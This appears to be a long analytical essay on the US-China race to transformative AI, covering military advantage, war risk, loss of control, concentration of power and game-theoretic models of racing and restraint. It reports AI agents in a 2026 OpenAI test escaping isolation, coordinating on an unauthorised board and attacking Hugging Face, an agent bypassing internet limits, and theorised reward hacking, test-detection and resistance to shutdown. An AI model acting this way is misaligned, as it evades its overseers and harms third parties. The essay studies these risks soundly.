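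Theft could end this period early or prevent it. Aschenbrenner warned that American AI companies were then easy for China to infiltrate, and that someone could explain the key algorithms in a one-hour call. A thief could also take the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever stole the weights of an automated researcher could start their own intelligence explosion, perhaps with fewer precautions. Aschenbrenner also thought China could build the necessary data centres. In ten years it had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States had in total, and its best AI chips offered perhaps a half or a third of the performance of Nvidia's for the same money.

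His remedy is much stricter security. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, doubt this would work, since even the Manhattan Project leaked vital information to the Soviet Union. They add that severe security could deter the best researchers, and that gathering a project in one place would make it easier to destroy.

The argument for racing depends on a very fast intelligence explosion. If AI improved gradually, rivals could keep rough military parity and would see a decisive advantage coming early enough to interfere. The race to transformative AI would then look much more like conventional rivalry.

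### From a technological lead to military dominance

Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show how much a long lead in military technology can matter. He estimates that the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq. Although Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, the ground war lasted only 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because billions of automated scientists would make decades of military advances in that time.

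The coalition, however, had already built its weapons and trained people to use them. James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed to the Perry World House collection, points out that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm must still be manufactured and then adopted by an armed force, which takes thousands of small decisions. People disagree about these decisions and hold back information, and more intelligence alone cannot remove such problems. Aschenbrenner expects robots to build factories quickly, and thinks a leading state might not need many factories, since superhuman hacking, for instance, might be enough to disable an enemy's forces.

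Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, whereas the United States and China both do. A nuclear-armed state can destroy an invader's cities even while its own army is losing. Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy but is quite secure against invasion because of its nuclear weapons. He compares past wars between great powers to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker state can win the auction if it cares more about the outcome. Economic growth from AI would not change this.

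The leader in AI could escape the threat of retaliation only by destroying all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once or building a nearly perfect defence. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could make both possible. Better sensors might find submarines and mobile missile launchers, mouse-sized drones might sabotage weapons on the ground, and automated factories might produce thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile.

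Fearon answers that the other side would respond, and could do so in many ways even without advanced AI. It could deploy decoys and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. It could decide where to move its weapons by tossing a coin, and no AI, however intelligent, could predict the result without information about the toss. If missile defences became too good, it could smuggle small bombs into the rival's territory, as criminals smuggle drugs. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences.

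An attacker would also be unlikely to destroy every warhead. If it had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 500 warheads, and the chances were independent, five would survive on average, and the chance that none survived would be below 1 per cent. A cyberattack on the command system might disable them all at once, but Fearon expects the effect to be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. No one could rehearse such an attack under real conditions, and a leader who ordered one would risk losing several cities if it failed.

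This argument is strong for any AI whose abilities people can now describe. It is weaker for a very fast intelligence explosion, because most countermeasures take time to build and a government might not realise it needed them. Fearon also admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people in charge of the weapons. He thinks people can't discuss policy usefully if they may credit AI with any power that physics allows. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. That is true, but it gives no reason to think this particular threat is probable.

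The United States has held a decisive weapon alone before, from 1945, when it built the first atomic bombs, until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. In those four years it did not disarm the Soviet Union or stop the Soviet bomb programme, and its monopoly did not deter Moscow from blockading West Berlin in 1948. In 1946 it also proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have given an international authority control of atomic energy, but the Soviet Union refused.

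The refusal is a problem for Aschenbrenner's proposal that the United States offer China a deal once an American victory is certain. China would accept rules on safety and proliferation in return for a promise of non-interference and a share of the benefits. He cites the nuclear non-proliferation regime as a precedent. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty dates from 1968, almost two decades after the American nuclear monopoly ended, and the United States negotiated it with the Soviet Union as a fellow nuclear power.

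Those who believe in a decisive advantage can reply that America had few atomic bombs in the 1940s and could not use them without mass killing. Superintelligence would supply many kinds of weapon, and some might disable a rival's AI programme without killing anyone, which would make a government more willing to use them. Even so, the 1940s show that a country can hold an enormous military advantage for years and be unwilling or unable to make it permanent.

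### Two accounts of how racing goes wrong

Katzke and Futerman and Rendall and colleagues each list three dangers of racing to superintelligence, but the lists differ.

| Danger | Katzke and Futerman | Rendall and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A rival wins | The fear that makes states race | One of the three risks |
| War | A rational response to a rival's project | A serious risk, though leaders may not believe in the threat |
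| Loss of control | More likely if AI gives a decisive advantage | Potentially the worst risk |
| Extreme concentration of power at home | One of the three risks, and a threat to democracy | A side point |

The lists differ partly because they serve different arguments. Katzke and Futerman assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage, and try to show that anyone who believes this should be afraid of racing. In their account, a country must get past war, then loss of control, then concentrated power to gain anything from winning. They conclude that states would prefer mutual restraint if each could trust the other to hold back. Rendall and colleagues assess how dangerous a race would be in the real world, so they also count the possibility that the United States would lose.

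Fearon would put a different danger near the top. He expects AGI to help individuals and small groups make biological and chemical weapons and spread distrust until a society can no longer act together. This could hurt both the United States and China, whichever was ahead. Aschenbrenner also worries about such weapons, and gives the example of North Korea using millions of AI scientists to expand its biological weapons programme.

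### War

If superintelligence would let one country disarm all the others, those others would have a strong reason to stop its project before it succeeded. Katzke and Futerman think a threatened state might attack data centres and chip factories with conventional weapons or cyberattacks, hoping to keep the war limited. They see a dilemma for the United States: if China can steal American research, it will keep up and America will gain little by racing, but if China cannot, it has more reason to attack.

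They consider three ways war might be avoided. China might fail to see how important superintelligence is, but then the United States would have nobody to race against. The United States might hide its project, but power use, supply chains and the movements of researchers would probably reveal it. Or China might hold back from attacking because it thought it could win the race, but the race would then have to be so close that neither side could risk pausing for safety.

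In *Panda vs. Eagle*, a reply to Aschenbrenner published by the Future of Life Institute, Brakel (2024) considers pre-emptive military action by China and Russia likely. Rendall and colleagues are more doubtful, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and attacking a nuclear power over seemingly harmless computing would be extraordinarily reckless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and leaders might take a similar risk if they could see an intelligence explosion under way in a rival country. Governments might also threaten sabotage to deter each other from racing.

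A government has much less reason to attack if it believes, as Fearon does, that nuclear deterrence would survive. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the Perry World House collection, stresses that leaders act on what they believe a technology can do, whether or not they are right. Fearon considers a premeditated first strike unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike.

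Such a crisis would be more dangerous because AI is hard to count. Sarah Kreps argues in the same collection that the greatest danger is a long period when nobody knows how close a rival is to AGI, so she thinks a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage, by contrast, sees speed as the problem because it leads companies and countries to neglect safety and security. Kreps's case also depends on openness, but a government that believed it was racing for a decisive advantage would have strong reason to keep its progress secret.

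Pressure to automate military decisions could extend to launching nuclear weapons. Several countries have promised not to allow this, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep such a promise. The Soviet Union built a system known as the "dead hand" to automate part of the decision to retaliate, and a weaker state that feared a surprise attack might want something similar. AI might judge more calmly than frightened people do, but enemies can manipulate today's systems, which can also miss things that people grasp intuitively. Rendall and colleagues cite the strategist Kenneth Payne, who suggests that a machine designed on the assumption that opponents are rational might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided.

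Taiwan is an obvious place for a war to start, because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims it as its territory. Aschenbrenner asks readers to imagine that most of the world's uranium had been in Berlin in 1960. The comparison is apt because Berlin was already the most dangerous point of the Cold War without the uranium. If the American and Chinese governments both believed that chips would decide who dominated the world, each would be less willing to let the other control the island.

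In a war game called Intelligence Rising, 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers played out a race to AGI. TIME reports that the US team cut off all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of an invasion of Taiwan. Nobody spent anything on safety that turn. One team eventually released a model without being sure it was safe, and the model escaped and destroyed humanity. Katzke and Futerman cite a study of many such games, in which teams that were behind regularly turned to military force. But the designers wrote the rules on the assumption that very powerful AI will arrive soon and will probably be dangerous, so the games are evidence only of how people behave when they accept that assumption.

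### Loss of control

A country could also win the race without a war and then lose control of what it had built. Developers train a modern AI system by rewarding it for doing what they want, rather than by writing its goals directly, and they cannot easily tell which goals lie behind its behaviour. A system may find unintended ways to earn the reward, or behave well in training and differently afterwards. Models can now often detect when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test is less reassuring than it was.

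A superintelligence could be dangerous without being hostile. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more power and resources, so a system with slightly wrong goals might take resources that people need. Rendall and colleagues argue that a superintelligence would also have reason to stop people from switching it off, because it could not achieve its goal once it was off. It might copy itself to other computers, or persuade people to leave it running.

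Katzke and Futerman argue that loss of control is more likely, and would be worse, if superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage, though they take no position on how likely it is in general. An AI that could defeat every army could also defeat the army of the country that built it. Since only very fast progress would produce such an advantage, safety researchers would have little time to adapt their methods to each new generation of AI.

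Competition would leave companies and governments with even less time. They would move money and chips from safety to capability, keep their work secret, and find it harder to share safety research with the other side. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might tolerate a "double-digit risk" of losing control if they thought the alternative was falling behind a rival.

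Aschenbrenner agrees that a close race would be extremely dangerous, but concludes that the United States should build a bigger lead. With a two-year lead, it could pause for six months during an intelligence explosion to make its AI safe, which it could not do with a two-month lead. He thinks an early treaty would fail because either side could gain a huge advantage by secretly breaking it.

His plan relies on the same lead for both safety and military advantage, however, so every month the United States spends on safety reduces its military lead. A larger lead also gives a rival more to fear and a stronger reason to attack. Rendall and colleagues add that he assumes Washington would want to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign of this in the Trump administration.

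An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 was a small practical example of AI agents acting outside their developer's control. The company was testing the hacking skills of about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated and published its findings in August. The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had authorised, and about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI discovered only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

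The incident shows that existing agents can get around restrictions, coordinate in large numbers and break into a real company's systems, and that their developer may learn of it only afterwards. It is much weaker evidence that AI will try to take power. OpenAI had given the agents hacking tasks, so attacking computers was already part of their work, and about 500 did not join in. METR concluded that those that did seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring system worked. That fits the concern about systems that pursue reward in unintended ways, but it does not show a desire to escape human control for good. The incident is also not evidence that rivalry between states makes such failures more common.

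Sceptics can also draw some comfort from the incident, because people discovered it, investigated it and published the details, so developers can learn from it. If AI improves gradually, there may be many such failures while the systems are still weak enough to contain, and each will help make the next generation safer. This reassurance is weakest if AI improves explosively, as the argument for racing assumes. It also fails if a more capable system learns to hide its misbehaviour.

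Rendall and colleagues report that 40 per cent of AI researchers in a 2023 survey saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. They also quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, which concluded that nobody could be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI was a large threat to humanity's survival or that it was no threat at all. Even a modest probability of catastrophe would matter a great deal to a government deciding whether to race, because its own country would be among the victims.

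### Power in too few hands

Even if a country avoids war and its AI obeys orders, its citizens could still lose if only a few people give the orders. Rulers have always needed the cooperation of soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse. Aschenbrenner describes a dictatorship in which robots do their work and obey one person without question. In his scenario, AI could watch every citizen for signs of disloyalty, and neither a coup nor a popular revolt could succeed. He has China in mind, and hopes that America's constitutional tradition would prevent such a dictatorship in the United States.

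Katzke and Futerman think this hope is misplaced. If superintelligence gives its owner a decisive advantage over foreign armies, then whoever controls it, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security services, also has a decisive advantage over the rest of the country. They suggest the AI would need to put constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, as a good soldier refuses an illegal order. Working out those principles would take time and public debate, and a country racing in secret would have little of either.

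Even if Fearon is right about nuclear deterrence, a small group could still use AI to seize power at home. China's government could use nuclear weapons to resist an American superintelligence, but American citizens have none to use against their own government. An AI far too weak to disarm China might therefore be strong enough to help with such a takeover. Fearon also objects to racing for unlimited power on the grounds that no system of accountability would be secure enough for people to trust even their own leaders with it.

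Courts, elections and a free press also make it harder to seize power in a democracy, and anyone who tried would face many of the practical obstacles that Fearon expects to slow military change. No single group can monopolise advanced AI while several firms have models of similar strength, but a race between states could weaken this defence. Brakel notes that Aschenbrenner expected the US government to take control of AGI development by 2028, which would put the competing firms' work under a single authority.

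## When racing is rational

Leaders could know that a race to transformative AI might end in war or loss of control and still have good reason to join it. Whether they do depends on how likely they think a catastrophe is and what they expect the rival to do. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, can show when racing makes sense, but people have to supply the payoffs and probabilities.

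### How beliefs about risk change the game

In this invented example, two states each choose whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 5. If either races and there is no catastrophe, the winner gets 10 and the loser gets 0. A state that races alone is then sure to win, and two racing states have equal chances. A catastrophe gives each state −20.

The probability of catastrophe is q if one state races and p if both do. A state that races alone can expect 10(1 − q) − 20q, or 10 − 30q. If both race, each can expect 5(1 − p) − 20p, or 5 − 25p. A state that holds back while its rival races can expect −20q.

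| | q = p = 0.1 | q = p = 0.25 | q = 0.2, p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Race alone | 7 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Both race | 2.5 | −1.25 | −5 |
| Hold back while the rival races | −2 | −5 | −4 |
| Resulting game | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma | Restraint is always best |

When the risk is 10 per cent, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both race and get 2.5 each, although each would get 5 if both held back. At 25 per cent, a state whose rival holds back gets 2.5 by racing and 5 by holding back too, but racing is still better if the rival races. This is a trust dilemma, in which each state should hold back if it is confident enough that the other will. In the last column, a second racer doubles the danger, and a state should hold back even if its rival races.

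The prizes are the same in every column, so which game the states are playing depends only on their beliefs about risk. Racing against a restrained rival is rational only if q is below one in six, or about 17 per cent. Racing against another racer is rational if p is below 0.2 + 0.8q.

The two governments may also disagree about the risk. Suppose one puts it at 10 per cent and the other at 25 per cent. The confident government will race whatever its rival does. The cautious one would prefer mutual restraint, but it will race too if it knows its rival's estimate. One confident government is therefore enough to start a race. A government that cared only about being ahead would race in all three columns, because a catastrophe that hurts both sides equally puts neither ahead.

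In conventional AI rivalry, one side's success is unlikely to ruin everyone, so q and p are close to zero. Two racing states then get 5 each, the same as if both had held back, while a state that holds back alone gets nothing and its rival gets 10, so competing is the obvious choice. The stakes are also lower than in this model, because the loser of an ordinary competition keeps much of what it has gained.

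Falling behind can be dangerous even in a race without a finish line. *AI Race*, Prasad and Welch's response to a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, compares AI to the battleship race between Britain and Germany before the First World War. Neither country could win for good, because the other could always build more ships, but each feared being weaker even for a while. *AI Race* argues that if China drew level with the United States in AI and did not expect to stay level, its leaders might see a shrinking opportunity to act against Taiwan. Prasad and Welch would reconsider their case for racing if fears about AI's threat to human survival became overwhelming, so their case too depends on beliefs about risk.

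### How much safety competitors give up

Racers also choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice for n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so a weaker team can win by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

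A high μ means capability matters more than risk-taking in deciding who wins. The teams also feel some enmity, e, towards one another, which ranges from 0, where a team does not care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows any capabilities, even its own. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than losing, so the expected gain is εse/μ. But the team wins with probability 1/n, and the cut makes it more likely by ε to cause a disaster if it does, so the expected loss is ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(ne). Since safety cannot exceed 1, the equilibrium safety level is min(1, μ/(ne)), and the risk of disaster is 1 minus that level.

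The table applies the model's formulas to two teams with μ = 0.5.

| Enmity | Nobody knows any capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 73% | 42% |

Reducing enmity lowers the risk in every column. The risk usually rises with more competitors. At an enmity of 0.25 and with no information, for example, it is zero with two teams and 60 per cent with five.

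Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information makes the race more dangerous. When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader lowers its safety level until the runner-up no longer gains by lowering its own. If the leader is only 0.1 ahead and enmity is 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.1, which means a 90 per cent chance of disaster. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks if that capability is low.

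This result may not count against letting rivals inspect each other, because the teams in the model choose once and cannot make agreements. Armstrong and colleagues also concede that secrecy makes trust harder to build. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms adjust their speed over time. When disaster risk is low, racing is the only possible outcome. At intermediate risk the firms may race or hold back, and at high risk restraint is the only possible outcome, which is the same order as in the example of the two states. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a while. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) has a similar result for firms that would stop if and only if their rivals stopped. When they cannot observe each other well, they enter a war of attrition, each hoping the other will give up first. Information therefore seems to do harm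 when it only shows rivals how close the race is, and to help when it lets them check that both are holding back.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) considers companies that share their technology by publishing every advance immediately. Because none can get ahead, they slow to the pace they would have chosen together. Real companies publish late and keep some research private, and what they publish also reaches foreign rivals.

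### Reasons for restraint

Katzke and Futerman argue that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. They assume that states care most about survival, which a race would threaten for every participant. In their illustration, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back alone.

A state with these payoffs needs only a little trust in its rival. If it thinks the rival will hold back with probability r, it can expect 10r from holding back and 2r + (1 − r) from racing, so it should hold back if r is above one in nine, or about 11 per cent. Katzke and Futerman conclude that inspections could be far from perfect and still support an agreement. But that conclusion depends heavily on the payoffs. In the trust dilemma in the first table, a state needs 60 per cent confidence that its rival will hold back, and the United States and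 China could easily have a level of confidence in each other between 11 and 60 per cent.

They accept that a state may rationally risk everyone's survival. In one of their examples, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back. It considers Chinese dominance as bad as loss of control, so it goes ahead. But an agreement that brought the chance of China building superintelligence below 10 per cent would make restraint the safer choice.

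Very fast progress could undermine such an agreement. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two countries that both gain if they hold back together, but either is exposed if it holds back alone. In the model, an agreement between equals lasts only if the lead a country would need to win decisively after breaking it is long enough. If superintelligence came quickly and brought a decisive advantage, as Katzke and Futerman assume, restraint would be more valuable, but cheating briefly would also be more rewarding.

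*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when self-interest alone would lead two states to pause work on superintelligence. It is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence until it is shown to be safe. In the model, a state that pauses is perfectly safe but slower. A state that races has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins. Armstrong and colleagues assumed that a disaster was never worse than a hated rival's victory, but in this model it can be much worse.

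For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race, with fairly little uncertainty about the technology, the paper's formulas give two thresholds for the harm of a catastrophe relative to the value of winning safely. If the harm is less than about 1.6 times that value, both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they face a trust dilemma. Above 8.9 times, each should pause even if the other races. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because neither state can then be confident that racing will bring victory.

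When one state is clearly ahead, it can often pause without losing its lead, while the state behind may race because it sees a chance to overtake. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some evidence that people respond this way. Participants in a simplified race were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind, and they also reacted to their opponent's earlier choices. Governments may behave differently from participants in an experiment, but the result is a reason to be cautious about assuming that a large American lead would make China more careful.

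Roussel and colleagues believe that governments increasingly see loss of control as harmful, which would make a pause more likely. As evidence they cite warnings from researchers, a declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, and the safety institutes that several governments have founded since. This evidence shows growing concern, but not whether any government considers a catastrophe more than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. A government can easily sign a declaration and fund an institute while it continues to race.

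Grace (2023), in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity*, an essay for TIME, rejected the comparison with an arms race because one side can win an arms race, while the winner of a race to build advanced AI might be the AI. She imagined people on thin ice who could all reach what they wanted by stepping carefully. One of them knows that sprinting might break the ice under everybody, but thinks he can sprint more carefully than Bob, who might go first. Grace argued that moving slowly could be best even for an individual. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, again argued that going fast may not be good even for selfish people who are obviously racing.

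The person on the ice resembles a developer that races because it trusts its own precautions more than its rival's. Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, calls this motive "benevolent preemption". Suppose each of the two states in the first example puts the risk at 10 per cent if it races alone and at 40 per cent if its rival does. Each then expects 7 from racing alone, 5 from mutual restraint and −8 from letting the rival race. Both have strong reasons to start racing, though at least one must be wrong to think it is the more careful.

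### The case for racing

Advocates of racing often argue that China will race whatever the United States does. If so, American restraint would leave much of the danger in place and let China win. Tan states a version of this argument mathematically. If a catastrophe is equally likely whichever side builds AGI, and would hurt both sides equally, then the expected harm is the same whether a state races or waits, so it doesn't affect which choice is better for that state.

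In the first example this happens whenever p and q are equal. If its rival is already racing, a state then gains 5(1 − q) by joining in, which is positive unless catastrophe is certain. Tan expects this reasoning to hold even after serious accidents. The race would stop only if the loser kept something of value or the racers bore more of the harm from a disaster themselves. But the cancellation fails if a second racer adds much to the danger, and it is not a reason to start a race against a rival that is holding back.

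A lead might also allow more time for safety work, which is one reason Aschenbrenner wants a large one. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes and rejects another argument for moving fast. According to this argument, safety researchers may learn most from the most capable models, and future models may do much of the safety research, so a slowdown would delay safety work too.

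Suppose the risk is 25 per cent whether one state races or both do, but an American lead, used well, would cut it to 15 per cent and give the United States an 80 per cent chance of winning a safe race. If China will race anyway, the United States could expect 3.8 from racing and −5 from holding back, which is a strong reason to race. Mutual restraint would still be better, at 5. But if the United States trusted itself to keep the risk at 15 per cent when racing alone, it could expect 5.5 from breaking an agreement. A state's confidence that it would be careful can therefore turn a trust dilemma back into a prisoner's dilemma.

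Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that if AI develops twice as fast, safety researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before a more capable one replaces it. Much safety research also consists of testing whether a model is dangerous, which is of little use to a developer under too much competitive pressure to stop when the results are bad. Other precautions depend on laws and international agreements, which better AI cannot speed up much. Rendall and colleagues add that those most willing to abandon safety may reach superintelligence first, so the leader may not be one that would use its lead carefully.

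This reply is strongest against a race that never slows down and weaker against Aschenbrenner's plan to go fast now and pause later. In Gan's model, slower progress reduces risk only if safety research advances enough in the meantime, because it also leaves people exposed for longer to any dangerous models that already exist.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also revise the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma in which each state gets 3 if both hold back, 4 if it races alone, 2 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. They lower the payoff from 2 to 1 if both race, because of the dangers, and from 4 to 3 for a state that races alone, because they doubt the winner would gain a decisive advantage.

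Under the revised payoffs, a state that races alone gains no more than it would under mutual restraint. But racing is still never worse than holding back, and if the rival races, its payoff is higher by 1. The case against racing therefore also relies on the claims that cooperation brings benefits of its own and that one state's choice affects the other's. If the United States races, it gives China a reason to do the same, so the prediction that China will race could be self-fulfilling. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if it is certain its rival will race regardless, because they consider such certainty unrealistic.

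States can also use penalties to change the payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma in the first table, a state that races alone gains 2 compared with mutual restraint, so any penalty greater than 2 would turn the game into a trust dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest severe economic sanctions as a starting point. They also consider threats to sabotage a rival's AI projects, but warn that these could lead to nuclear escalation and would deter only leaders who believed them.

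### How AI companies behaved in 2026

AI companies face a commercial version of this choice. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. This fits both the prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma, since in each a player that holds back alone gets the worst result. It also fits the argument that a lead leaves time for safety work. But if every company followed the same rule and none had a significant lead, none would pause, however dangerous the models became.

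OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless paused some work later in the year. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, or training by reward, until 28 August. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks and halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills.

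OpenAI went further in September, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the company said it would stop other training and testing in which its most capable models use software tools, and would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

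A simple prisoner's dilemma does not explain these pauses, since each company stopped some work without an apparent guarantee that its rivals would do the same. The companies may have become more worried about catastrophe, or they may have been protecting themselves, because a company whose agents break into other people's computers risks lawsuits and lost customers. The second explanation would support Tan's view that racers become more careful when they bear more of the consequences. The pauses were also limited, and OpenAI lifted its August hold within weeks, so the companies may have given up little by stopping. The pauses are only weak evidence that companies would give up a long lead for safety, and weaker evidence about states, which no court or customer can punish in the same way.

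Gan estimates how much difference one company's restraint could make. In this model, three companies race from AI that automates the engineering of AI models to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. This takes them 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A common limit on research would lengthen the race to 69 months and reduce the risk to about 4 per cent. If only one company obeyed the limit, its rivals would slow down only partly, so most of the benefit requires a rule that binds every company.

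These numbers are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that the companies would race at that speed. The comparison still shows why a brief pause may achieve little. A developer that halves the share of computing power it devotes to research delays the end point by only four months, from 18 to 22, because its supply of chips keeps growing.

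Amodei tried to solve this problem in September by proposing that the industry pace itself. But a limit that bound only American companies would leave Chinese developers free to continue, so Washington would still have to decide whether to trust Beijing to hold back too.

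## Whether the two contests can be kept apart

The contest over ordinary AI and the race to transformative AI share most of their inputs. A limit meant for one can therefore set a country back in the other, and help for ordinary industry can speed up the race to transformative AI. If two governments could keep the contests apart, they would find it easier to hold back from transformative AI, because neither would have to give up better factories or a stronger army.

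### One data centre, two uses

The H200, an AI chip from the American company Nvidia, can do about 10^15 (a million billion) operations a second when training a model, and a developer might achieve 40 per cent of that in practice. At that rate, a data centre with 100,000 H200s would do 10^26 operations in 29 days, enough to train a model that an American export rule of January 2025 would have counted among the most advanced.

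The company then runs the finished model on the same chips for paying customers. A bank uses it to write software, a manufacturer to plan production, and an air force to search satellite pictures. These uses belong to conventional AI rivalry. The company spends the income on a second data centre and a more capable model. It also sets aside some chips in the first data centre for copies of the model that look for better ways to train AI. The first data centre now also serves the race to transformative AI, with the same chips and engineers as before.

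An outside observer might recognise a large training run from its electricity use, but would find it much harder to tell whether a copy of the model was writing software for a bank or for its own developer, since the work is nearly the same. Programming is one of the most useful things a model can do for a business and a large part of AI research, so an engineer who makes the model a more reliable programmer for the bank also makes it a better AI researcher.

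Commercial incentives also make the two contests hard to separate. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Keep the Future Human* that companies want AGI because it could replace workers one for one. He writes that customers will pay thousands of dollars a year to replace an employee, but not for a tool that makes an employee more productive. Labour costs are a substantial part of the roughly $100 trillion world economy, so capturing even a fraction of them would bring in trillions a year. If he is right, the most profitable product in the ordinary rivalry is the same general, independent system that the race aims to build.

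The two contests overlap less in the use of AI than in the chips and models behind it. In the Astral Codex Ten blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander divides the competition into compute, models and applications. When a hospital reorganises its appointments around an AI model, it benefits, but only the fee it pays the developer could help anyone build superintelligence. Governments therefore have more room to treat the contests differently in applications.

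### Stopping at tools

Aguirre would separate the two contests by the kind of AI that companies build. He wants them to make tools that people can control, and to stop short of systems that are highly intelligent, general and autonomous all at once. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins is very capable, but it does one job and does not act by itself. A self-driving car acts by itself, but only on roads. States could keep developing both kinds of system and still get much of the economic and military value of AI.

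Aguirre thinks states would lose little by stopping there. They race to AGI assuming that whoever builds it can control it and will gain power from it, and he believes both assumptions are probably false. A government that expects to keep control of AGI will see stopping as a large sacrifice.

The line is hard to draw because autonomy comes in degrees and users can add it after a model is trained. A chatbot waits for instructions, but a user can turn it into an agent without further training by writing a short program that gives it a goal and access to other software, then prompts it again after every step. An inspector who examined only the model would miss the change. Companies in both countries already sell such agents, and China has adoption targets for them, so Aguirre's line would now divide an existing market.

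### Setting a threshold

A government could instead limit the computing power used to train a model. The January 2025 rule required permission to export the weights of models trained with 10^26 operations or more, according to ExecutiveGov's *BIS Outlines Rules Framework for Advanced AI Models, Chips Distribution* (2025), though it exempted open models from the United States and allied countries. A threshold like this is attractive because a developer can calculate before training starts whether a model will reach it, and because most businesses would never come near it.

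But a fixed compute threshold goes out of date. If better algorithms make training three times as efficient every year, as Aschenbrenner estimated, a model that needs 10^26 operations today will need only about a ninth as many in two years, and the threshold would miss systems it was meant to catch. Lowering it to keep up would gradually bring in ordinary companies. Developers can also make a small model more capable by distilling a larger one into it or by letting it reason for longer before it answers. Alexander mentions tags that would let governments track where chips are and how people use them. The tags might reveal a very large training run, but they would help less if a developer split the work among many sites or trained a smaller model that was just as dangerous.

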